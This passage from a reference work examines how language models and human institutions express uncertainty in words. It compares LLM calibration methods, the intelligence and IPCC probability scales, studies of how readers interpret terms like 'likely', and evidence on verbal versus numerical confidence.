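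Their algorithm starts with human values for the phrases. If "likely" currently stands for 0.70, the factors predict 0.60, and the algorithm weights the two equally, it estimates the probability behind that response as 0.65. It then adjusts the factor weights and phrase values to fit these estimates better, and repeats. The phrases must stay in their usual order, so "likely" can't end up below "unlikely". When the researchers kept the phrases fixed at their human values, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped by 6.8%.

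The approach assumes that the model uses the phrases consistently. He and colleagues checked the order of its responses over 7,680 pairs of combinations and found 87.6% agreement. This is good support for a stable order within a task, but leaves about one pair in eight unexplained. The fitted numbers also describe the model's own judgement, so if the model is too optimistic about loans, a faithful translation of "likely" will be too optimistic as well.

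### Changing the word instead of the table

VOCAL gives each marker a single value, while *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives each phrase a Beta distribution. For example, "maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), a symmetric curve that peaks at 50%. Their method also keeps the meanings of the phrases fixed and changes which phrase the speaker uses, whereas VOCAL keeps the model's words and changes the numbers attached to them.

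For every pair of phrases, the method calculates how much the calibration error would change if the speaker replaced one with the other. It then chooses a set of replacements using optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another while keeping a chosen total as small as possible. A further term penalizes large changes in how often the speaker uses each phrase. The method might, for example, change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". It doesn't specify which 30%, so the researchers chose settings that mostly avoid splitting a phrase's uses in this way.

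They first tried the method on radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one hospital. The X-ray report counted as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. The radiologists tended to be underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with "likely". For oedema, a build-up of fluid, the method's correction was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". The radiologists also differed in which phrases they favoured and how well calibrated they were, much as models would if this view is right.

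The tests on language models had mixed results. The models chose from 12 phrases, using curves supplied by GPT-4o. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method cut the expected calibration error of three large models from 0.22–0.28 to 0.04–0.10. On SciQ, it cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's error from 0.17 to 0.06, but the errors of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already low at 0.07 and 0.06, each rose by 0.01.

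Much of the improvement on TruthfulQA could have come from lowering confidence on every answer, because the models were right only about a third of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). After the replacements, it was 0.21 for all three models. A model that said "34%" every time and was right 34% of the time would score 0.22. So the new phrases matched the models' overall accuracy much better, but still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

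Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's phrases and curves gave better calibration than curves from a survey of people. This supports the idea that models have their own usage, but it is a problem for human readers, who will interpret the new phrases by their own curves, not GPT-4o's.

### Rewriting the whole answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* fits a distribution to the whole answer, because markers can affect one another and depend on the words around them. Three small language models each give three ratings of how confident an answer sounds, and a Beta distribution summarises the nine ratings. A correction fitted to questions with known answers then moves the distribution's mean but leaves the sum of its two parameters unchanged, because that sum reflects how closely the ratings agree. For example, a correction that lowers the mean from 0.80 to 0.60 changes Beta(16,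 4) to Beta(12, 8).

The software then picks, from a prepared list of hedges, the five whose curves are closest to the corrected one, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer. Across five open models and three sets of questions, rewriting reduced calibration error by up to 58% when the correction came from the same set of questions. It also worked better than asking the model to hedge.

The method worked best when it ignored the model's original wording. This version had the model answer each question 20 times and measured how many of the answers agreed in meaning, instead of rating how confident an answer sounded. It then rewrote the answer with hedges that matched the level of agreement. Its success is good evidence that software can add suitable hedges to an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model's own hedges were consistent.

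The three rating models also scored the rewritten answers, so the improvement is in their ratings of how confident the answers sound. The researchers compared the ratings with a set of human annotations but didn't test whether people make better decisions with the rewritten answers.

### Keeping the translation up to date

The methods differ in what someone has to provide and in how much work a new model creates:

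| Method | What someone has to provide | What the reader needs | What to redo for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOCAL | 300 questions per dataset with known answers | The fitted table, or software that applies it | The whole table |
| Wang and colleagues' replacements | About 400 to 500 questions per dataset with known answers, and a curve for each phrase | To read the phrases as the curves assume | The replacements, but not the curves |
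| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Known answers to 30% of each dataset, a list of rated hedges and a model to do the rewriting | To read the hedges as the rating models do | The correction, but not the list |

The hardest part of measuring a model's usage is getting known answers to compare its statements with. A hospital can check X-ray reports against CT scans, but someone asking a chatbot about their taxes has no such record, so a developer or an independent tester would have to do the measuring. They might also need to measure each subject separately. In VOCAL's tables for GPT-3.5, "not completely confident" has a value of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions.

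A table fitted to one model can still be somewhat useful for another. When Duan and colleagues fitted values to one model's science answers and applied them to another's, AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. That supports reusing a table to decide which answers to check first, but it doesn't show that the values are accurate for the new model. Wang and colleagues found that their replacements followed a similar overall pattern across models but varied with the phrases each model used most. Models from the same company were more alike, so a table might remain more useful after an update than after a switch to another provider.

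Refitting takes more data than the small training sets suggest. If a marker appears in 100 answers and 82 are right, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points. With 10 answers and similar accuracy, it is about 24 points. Increasing VOCAL's training set from 100 to 500 examples raised AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A table fitted to as few as 100 examples for a new release may therefore be barely better than chance.

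## The view that the meaning has to be fixed by a published scale

A developer could decide what "likely" should mean, publish the definition and require the model to follow it, instead of measuring how the model uses the word. Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already do this with human writers. Their readers often can't check the evidence, and a misread word could affect a decision about going to war or building a sea wall.

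### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent's 1964 paper *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how one phrase led him to propose a scale for US intelligence. Kent served on the Board of National Estimates, which prepared the government's main intelligence assessments. In March 1951, the Board wrote in one of them that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

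Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they approved the sentence. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. The members had misunderstood one another before any reader saw the estimate, and the phrase was vague enough that none of them had noticed.

If ordinary usage were enough, it should have been enough for these experienced officials, who had worked on the same text. A translation table wouldn't have helped either, since it needs a long record of right and wrong forecasts. But "serious possibility" was an unusually bad phrase, because readers disagree most about what "possibility" means. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which accompanied Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

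Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed 11 phrases and tried to attach odds to each. They gave this up because their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers couldn't have recovered them from the words anyway. They then started from the numbers and kept five levels between impossibility and certainty:

| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 93% | 6 points |
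| "probable" | 75% | 12 points |
| "chances about even" | 50% | 10 points |
| "probably not" | 30% | 10 points |
| "almost certainly not" | 7% | 5 points |

Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym for "probable", which puts it between 63% and 87%. He kept "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to use it only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. They were never to modify it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

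Kent also had a rule for combined markers. In "we believe it is likely", he would have let "likely" set the odds and given "we believe" no effect. If each marker means 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, which no writer intends. Duan and colleagues' method averages the two markers instead. Chatbots also combine markers, so a scale for chatbots would need such a rule as well as a list of words.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that his numbers gave language a false precision. He couldn't answer their other argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent never got his chart printed in the estimates, and according to a CIA introduction to the essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

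### The official scales

US agencies eventually adopted a scale. The National Intelligence University traces part of the pressure for clearer standards to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, a flawed analysis that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 directive put this into the agencies' own rules. Its replacement, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms.

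The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). For climate science, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven main terms for likelihood.

| US Directive 203 | UK Probability Yardstick | IPCC guidance |
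|---|---|---|
| "almost no chance", "remote": 1–5% | "remote chance": above 0% to about 5% | "exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% |
| "very unlikely", "highly improbable": 5–20% | "highly unlikely": about 10–20% | "very unlikely": 0–10% |
| "unlikely", "improbable": 20–45% | "unlikely": about 25–35% | "unlikely": 0–33% |
| "roughly even chance", "roughly even odds": 45–55% | "realistic possibility": about 40% to below 50% | "about as likely as not": 33–66% |
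| "likely", "probable": 55–80% | "likely", "probable": about 55–75% | "likely": 66–100% |
| "very likely", "highly probable": 80–95% | "highly likely": about 80–90% | "very likely": 90–100% |
| "almost certain", "nearly certain": 95–99% | "almost certain": about 95% to below 100% | "virtually certain": 99–100% |

The UK government lists no revisions to its guidance since publishing it in March 2025. The amendments to the US directive describe changes to analysts' training and to the office that handles complaints about bias, but none to the scale.

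"Likely" has a different range in each column, and the three ranges overlap only between 66% and 75%. A 60% chance is "likely" on the US and UK scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An 85% chance is "likely" only on the IPCC's. The averages from the human surveys, 66% in the pooled table and 72% in Lichtenstein and Newman's study, both fall within the overlap, so the official definitions are close to ordinary usage, though their endpoints differ.

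The scales differ most at the top. The US and UK scales use "likely" in something like the way Ana did in the earlier example, with stronger words replacing it at high probabilities. The IPCC scale follows Ben's usage, in which "likely" has no upper limit, so a result with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". This is logically consistent, but most people wouldn't read the word that way, since a reader who sees "likely" will usually assume that the writer had a reason not to write "very likely".

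The UK yardstick has the opposite problem, because its ranges have gaps. It has no term for a chance of exactly 50%, and "realistic possibility" covers only chances just below that. Kent would also have objected to the phrase, because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility". The yardstick does at least define the phrase. UK Defence Intelligence published an explanation of the yardstick for the public during Russia's war in Ukraine, when it was posting assessments on Twitter.

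### Why likelihood is kept apart from confidence

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. A likelihood describes an event, while a confidence level describes the evidence and reasoning behind the analyst's judgment. ODNI says the rule is meant to avoid confusion. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" could think a coup is *very* unlikely.

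Suppose one analyst knows of 100 comparable situations, 30 of which ended in a coup, and another knows of 10, three of which did. Both put the chance at 30%, and both should write "unlikely". If they then learn of one more case that ended in a coup, the first analyst's figure rises to 31 out of 101, or 30.7%, while the second's rises to 4 out of 11, or 36.4%. The second analyst's judgment is less stable, and a decision-maker who can wait for more evidence would want to know that.

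The UK government has analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and changeable the situation is. The IPCC uses five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to treat these levels as probabilities, and not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. IPCC authors usually give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high.

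Work on language models often puts probability and confidence on one scale. Duan and colleagues' table of human values, for instance, has entries for both "fairly confident" and "most likely". This does little harm for questions with a fixed answer, because the probability that the answer is right and the model's confidence in it are nearly the same thing. In forecasts, the two can differ. A model can have high confidence, based on good evidence, that the chance of rain is 30%, or it can output "50%" because it has no relevant information. A scale for chatbots would have to specify whether its words describe probability or confidence.

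### Whether readers follow the IPCC scale

Experiments can test the poets' argument about readers. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a best estimate, a lowest value and a highest value for the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group got no guidance. A second saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence. One of these groups saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

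Giving readers the table alone made little difference. The share of readers whose range for "very likely" lay wholly within the official one was 3% without the table and 6% with it. For "likely", the shares were 8% and 16%. This test is strict, because a reader who puts "likely" at 60% to 90% fails it. Checking only readers' best estimates is more lenient, but 53% of those estimates still fell outside the official ranges when the sentences had no numbers. Printing the numbers in the sentences reduced this to 41%.

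The median best estimates show where readers went wrong:

| Word | IPCC range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| "likely" | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| "unlikely" | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| "very unlikely" | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than intended. The shift was largest for "very unlikely", which had the same median as "unlikely" when the text gave no numbers. Without numbers, 64% of readers also ranked at least one pair of words the wrong way round, compared with 50% of those who saw numbers. In the surveys of single words, the order had been the most stable part of people's usage.

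Some of this disagreement may come from how the sentences were worded. To get enough examples of each word, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and three of the four then had double negatives, such as a statement that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Someone who misses the second negative will answer near the wrong end of the scale. But readers also disagreed about "likely" and "very likely", where the results don't have this problem. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70% in a statement about past temperatures, and the researchers found it hard to believe that the IPCC had meant anything so low.

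Readers did pay attention to the numbers they saw. Those who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, 11 points wide for "very likely" compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range. So the IPCC could tell readers when it is surer than usual by giving a narrower range with the same word.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's statements to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the range beside the word again improved agreement. Budescu recommends always printing the range, and changing the scale so that the ranges don't overlap and better match what the public already takes the words to mean. "Likely", for instance, might become 60% to 85%.

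His evidence for the second change is that ranges fitted to Americans' answers agreed with about 40% of Australian and British readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges. Part of this gain probably comes from widening the narrow ranges at the ends of the scale, since a wider range agrees with more people's readings. If "very likely" covered everything from 60% to 100%, nearly everyone would comply, but readers would learn less from the term. The proposal still makes sense as a compromise, because an institution has less to teach readers if it starts from a meaning they already roughly agree on.

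### Whether readers follow the intelligence scale

Directive 203 should be easier to follow, because its ranges don't overlap. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested it on 924 people, just over half of them from Australia, who had earlier signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the authors meant. The researchers presented the scale in different ways:

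| How readers got the scale | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the width of the range that the reader's and official ranges share, divided by the total width they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, they share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. This measure gives precise readers low scores even when they are right. Someone who puts "likely" at 60% to 70% falls entirely within the official 55% to 80%, but scores only 10 out of 25, or 40%. The 32% for readers with no guidance therefore makes them look worse than they were, and the 59% is a fairer guide to how often they would have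 been misled.

That 59% is still much higher than the rates found for the IPCC scale. In an earlier experiment with IPCC statements that Wintle and colleagues cite, 21% of best estimates were in range without guidance and 30% with the numbers in the text. The samples and statements differed, so the scales can't account for the whole difference, but the directive's ranges are closer to ordinary usage. Readers' average best estimate for "likely" was 73%, well inside the directive's range. Their answers for "unlikely" were more scattered, and agreement was lowest for that word.

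Readers also tended to ignore guidance that took effort to reach. Fewer than half of those with the link clicked it, and those who did opened the table for about two of the eight statements. A definition of "likely" on a chatbot developer's website would take even more effort to reach than a link beside the sentence.

The success of the brackets supports the published scale less than it seems to. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" can answer the researchers' question by copying the numbers, without learning what the word means. The experiments didn't test whether readers who saw a bare "likely" a week later would remember its range. If readers follow the scale only when the numbers are in front of them, they are relying mostly on the numbers, and the writer could perhaps leave out the word.

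The UK government keeps the words because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than most intelligence judgments are. But a printed range can show how imprecise a judgment is. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range without the word when there is enough information to give one. Writers can get used to giving numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put a score out of ten after its probability words between 2004 and 2011. The staff resisted at first, but they got used to it and paid more attention to their estimates.

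### A scale for chatbots

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about how confident it is, but doesn't define the words that express confidence or give a percentage for "likely". An outsider checking whether Claude complies must first decide what those words mean, and can choose a reading that makes Claude look good or bad.

A published scale would settle in advance what "likely" means. In the hypothetical case from the start of this reference, a model said "likely" in 200 answers and was right in 85% of them. It should have said "very likely" under Directive 203 and "highly likely" under the UK yardstick, while "likely" was correct under the IPCC's definition. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the breach of Directive 203 is only just detectable. But more answers could confirm or refute it. ODNI similarly asks analysts to be precise so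 that their judgments can later be checked for accuracy.

Grouping probabilities into a few words loses little information. Suppose a well-calibrated model follows Directive 203, and its confidence when it says "likely" is spread evenly from 55% to 80%. A reader who always assumes the midpoint, 67.5%, is off by at most 12.5 points. For a range of width *w*, this adds *w*²/12 to the reader's average Brier score, here 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. Misreading the word raises the score far more. The individual readings that Vogel and colleagues cite run from 50% to 95%. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 50% adds a further (0.675 − 0.50)², or 0.03, and one who takes it to mean 95% adds 0.08. Even the smaller of these is about six times what the coarse scale adds.

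In some ways a model should be easier to hold to a scale than Kent's colleagues were. Kent complained that nobody could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had scribbled on a draft was not allowed. Software could check every answer for probability words that aren't on the list. It could also print the range after each one that is, the format that worked best with readers. Developers could also train the model on a fixed scale, as Eikema and colleagues did with ranges based on human surveys.

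None of this makes the model's probabilities correct. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, Directive 203 requires "very likely", and the range added in brackets will be "80–95%". Both overstate how often the answers are right. Readers may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with a range, because the numbers look like the result of a measurement.

It is also unclear which scale a chatbot should use. Kent found that photo-interpreters, who had defined their terms carefully, used "possible" for roughly what he called "probable", and "probable" for roughly what he called "almost certain". Today's scales conflict in a similar way. If a chatbot summarising climate risks repeats an IPCC finding that something is "very likely", the phrase means at least 90%. Under Directive 203 it means 80% to 95%, so software that automatically added the Directive's ranges to the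 chatbot's answers would misreport the IPCC. The model would have to keep track of where each term came from, or translate it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* address the problem by requiring analysts to state and explain the meaning of any probability language that isn't from the yardstick.

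## The view that words depend too much on context to stand for a probability

A doctor who says "you will possibly lose some hearing" may be estimating a risk, breaking bad news gently, or protecting herself from blame in case she is wrong. On the sceptical view, hedges often serve several of these purposes at once. A survey average, a translation table and a published scale each give "possibly" one number or range, so a patient can't learn from them why the doctor used the word.

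This view holds that the same person can read a word differently depending on context, not only that people disagree with each other. If Ana reads "likely" as 77% and Ben reads it as 95%, a separate table of words and probabilities for each of them solves the problem. But if Ana reads "likely" as 75% for one event and 40% for another, even a table made just for her can't give one number that is right for both.

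### How common the event is

In the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts, "slight chance" means 10% or 20%, "chance" means 30% to 50%, and "likely" means 60% or 70%. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a study that gave weather forecasters statements about medicine instead. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39% when it was about a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common. When it was about life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare, they took it to mean 18%, which is below the official range.

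The official scale covers only rain, and the forecasters may follow it perfectly at work, so the experiment doesn't quite support Wallsten and Budescu's conclusion that "meanings cannot be legislated". The result is still a problem for a chatbot scale, because a chatbot may have to answer questions about rain, ankles and flu shots in one conversation.

The forecaster experiment comes from Wallsten and colleagues (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*. In a second experiment, students read matched forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate, meaning how probable it was before anyone made a forecast. Their readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate:

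reading = w × word + (1 − w) × base rate

Here w is the weight a reader gives to the word. Suppose a student takes "likely" on its own to mean 70% and gives the word and the base rate equal weight. The student would then read "likely" as 75% for an event with a base rate of 80%, and as 40% for one with a base rate of 10%. The base rate's effect was strong for words expressing neutral or high probabilities but much weaker for those expressing low ones, such as "rarely".

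Some of this shift is probably sensible. If "chance" fits anything from 10% to 50%, a doctor who uses it for a common injury probably has a figure near the top of that range in mind. A patient who assumes so is using background knowledge to narrow down a vague word. A table that translates words into probabilities can't reflect this knowledge unless it also contains a base rate for every event.

Context also increases disagreement. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies, one of political forecasters and one of students, in which people's readings of most expressions varied more in a specific context than without one. Most of the evidence for a shared meaning comes from surveys of isolated words, which may therefore overstate how much readers agree.

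### Severity and tact

Weber and Hilton (1990) found in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* that how people interpret a probability word also depends on how bad the event would be. In one experiment, people estimated what probability a doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first they gave lower numbers for more serious conditions, probably because serious illnesses tend to be rarer. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

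Later results are mixed. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, varied severity while controlling for base rates, and found that severity had a systematic effect in three studies. But Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients responded similarly to phrases about illness and death as side effects of a blood transfusion.

Tact may explain why severity matters. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common there. For each one, people rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor was unsure or was trying to announce the news tactfully. The final sample was 810 people,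 all of whom considered deafness the worse news. These are the averages of the probabilities that people rated highest:

| What people thought the doctor was doing | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| Being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

Within each row, the two conditions differ by at most three points. The overall gap of eight points comes almost entirely from how people were split between the rows, since 60% took the doctor to be tactful about deafness and only 17% about insomnia. If only 17% had done so for deafness too, its average would have been 0.83 × 55 + 0.17 × 74, or about 58%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave them almost the same probability, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

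People answered the question about tact after giving their ratings, so some may have chosen "tactful" to justify a high number. Even so, a single value for "possibly" would average over two uses of the word that differ by 14 to 19 points.

Speakers adjust for severity too. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) gave 152 science students in Boston one of four surveys each. Some students played a television forecaster who believed there was a 10% chance of a devastating hurricane, or of early snow flurries, and picked one of seven terms from the IPCC's scale. They tended to choose stronger terms for the hurricane. Others played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They most often took this to mean 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

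Patt and Schrag's explanation is that speakers exaggerate the chance of disasters and listeners discount for it, so the two roughly cancel out. A published scale would stop writers exaggerating, but readers might go on discounting and underestimate the worst risks. Another explanation, which can't account for the choices of the forecasters, who were given the same 10% chance for both events, is that viewers may have thought hurricanes rarely reach Boston. Viewers also gave the worse event a lower probability, while the French patients gave the worse event a higher one, which makes it harder to correct for severity.

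### Phrases that point in opposite directions

"There is a small chance the treatment will work" and "it is doubtful that the treatment will work" could both describe a 15% chance. But the first draws attention to success and naturally continues "because it has helped a few patients like you", while the second draws attention to failure and continues "because the disease has spread". The psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this a phrase's direction, and found that it affects what people recommend even when they judge the probabilities to be similar.

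Official scales don't remove the problem. A 42% chance is "unlikely" under the US intelligence directive but a "realistic possibility" on the UK yardstick. An American and a British analyst who agree on the number would therefore give their readers different impressions of it.

A phrase can have a direction and still stand for a stable probability, since both treatment phrases can mean 15% every time. The listener also learns something from the direction, so a table that translates both phrases as 15% gets the number right but loses the hint about whether to try the treatment.

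### Models without a speaker's motives

People can often tell why someone is hedging from what they know about the speaker. Patients know that doctors soften bad news, and managers know that employees hedge more with superiors. Ulmer and colleagues argue that this doesn't work with language models. Individual people tend to use uncertainty words consistently, but a model's choice of words depends on its training data, the conversation and its training to be helpful. People who assume a chatbot hedges for the same reasons as a doctor will therefore often misread it.

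They also found that researchers have mostly avoided the problem. Of the methods in the 53 papers they reviewed, 61% express uncertainty as numbers, and only 19% fit hedges naturally into the answer.

To test how much social context matters, Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. Without a role, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as the one with the monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. The calibration error of their stated numbers was as high as 44%.

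For words, the researchers used Yule's Y, which runs from −1, when boosters go only with wrong answers and hedges only with right ones, to 1, when the reverse is true. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 answers with boosters and 40 of 100 with hedges. The standard formula gives

Y = (√(80 × 60) − √(20 × 40)) / (√(80 × 60) + √(20 × 40)) ≈ 0.42

Scores ranged from perfect use to negative values, even though every role had the same questions. The extremes may exaggerate the instability, because Y reaches 1 whenever no hedged answer is right. A model that hedged only once, and was wrong that time, would score 1 no matter how many of its boosted answers were also wrong.

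The experiment also showed that the models' hedging varied with rank, as people's does, which complicates the claim that models lack the human side of hedging. Their hedging was not consistently related to whether the answer was right.

Ulmer and colleagues want models to imitate how people communicate uncertainty, which they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". This includes using similar expressions for similarly likely events across conversations. But people also hedge out of politeness, which made "possibly" so hard to interpret in the French experiment. If models copied that too, users would again have to guess what a hedge meant. A model that copied only the consistency of individual speakers would help users and come close to what the own-usage view needs.

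### Stating a number instead

The usual remedy is to replace the word with a number. Dhami and Mandel's review *Communicating Uncertainty Using Words and Numbers* (2022) argues that words are easy to misunderstand and that people generally prefer to receive numbers. Numbers also make speakers easier to hold to account. An economist who calls a recession "possible" looks right whether or not one happens, but if the economist says "80%" on ten occasions and only three recessions follow, that would suggest the estimates were too high.

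The evidence that numbers help the listener is clearer than the evidence that they improve the speaker's own judgment. The psychologist Alf Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people should judge uncertainty better in words, because everyday language for it is far older than probability theory. Wallsten and Budescu describe experiments in which the same people used both words and numbers. People revised their opinions after seeing new evidence about equally well in either format. When they judged whether factual statements were true, they were more overconfident using words than using numbers, excluding answers at the middle of the scale.

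Context affects numbers too. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", and those who thought it was Honolulu tended to call it "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group also remembered a higher number afterwards. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, point out that a rain forecast like the one in their title doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of, so people can interpret it in contradictory ways. Juanchich and Sirota (2015), in *Direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, cite studies in which listeners who assumed a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted both words and numbers upwards for bad outcomes.

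Using a number therefore makes clear what probability the speaker stated, although listeners may still interpret it differently. It also removes one large source of error, because nobody has to guess whether "chance" meant 18% or 39%.

### Words against numbers in models

A number stated by a language model is better than a verbal hedge only if the number is informative. To test whether it is better, researchers have to turn the model's words into numbers too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hedges are not directly comparable across answers, so researchers need an extra step to convert, say, "I am not very sure" into 0.3.

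Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three signals from 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in subjects from maths to law. One was the uncertainty score that the model stated. Another was its wording, which a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, converted into a score. The third was the probability the model had given to each token (a word or part of a word) in its response, averaged as follows:

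confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Averaged over all 80 models, wording beat the next-best signal by roughly 10% on both calibration error and AUROC. This is good evidence that a model's wording can carry useful information, but weaker evidence that hedges work better than numbers. A single prompt template asked for both, so each may have influenced the other. Small models also often ignored the instructions, and Llama tended to score those responses as very uncertain. Many of those responses were wrong, so failures to follow the format were counted as good hedging. The researchers had checked Llama's scoring only in a small experiment.

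A second study gives a less one-sided result. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models short factual questions under different prompts. With a plain question, the wording usually did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then told the models to hedge when uncertain, and compared the result with numbers that the models stated. These are four of the eleven models they tested on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

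| Model | Calibration error: words | Calibration error: numbers | AUROC: words | AUROC: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Words did much better than numbers for Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated numbers were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Numbers did better for GPT-5. The study reports 18 comparisons between words and numbers, eleven on SimpleQA and seven on two other sets of questions. Words had the lower calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in 15 of them. Numbers had the higher AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, in 11.

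The advantage in calibration may not reflect much self-knowledge. GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of SimpleQA right, and a model that hedges every answer to such hard questions will look better calibrated even if it can't tell which answers are wrong. The AUROC figures also count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of Claude Sonnet 4's 0.82 may come from declining questions rather than from its choice of hedges. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and models differ so much that it is risky to assume either format will work better on a new one.

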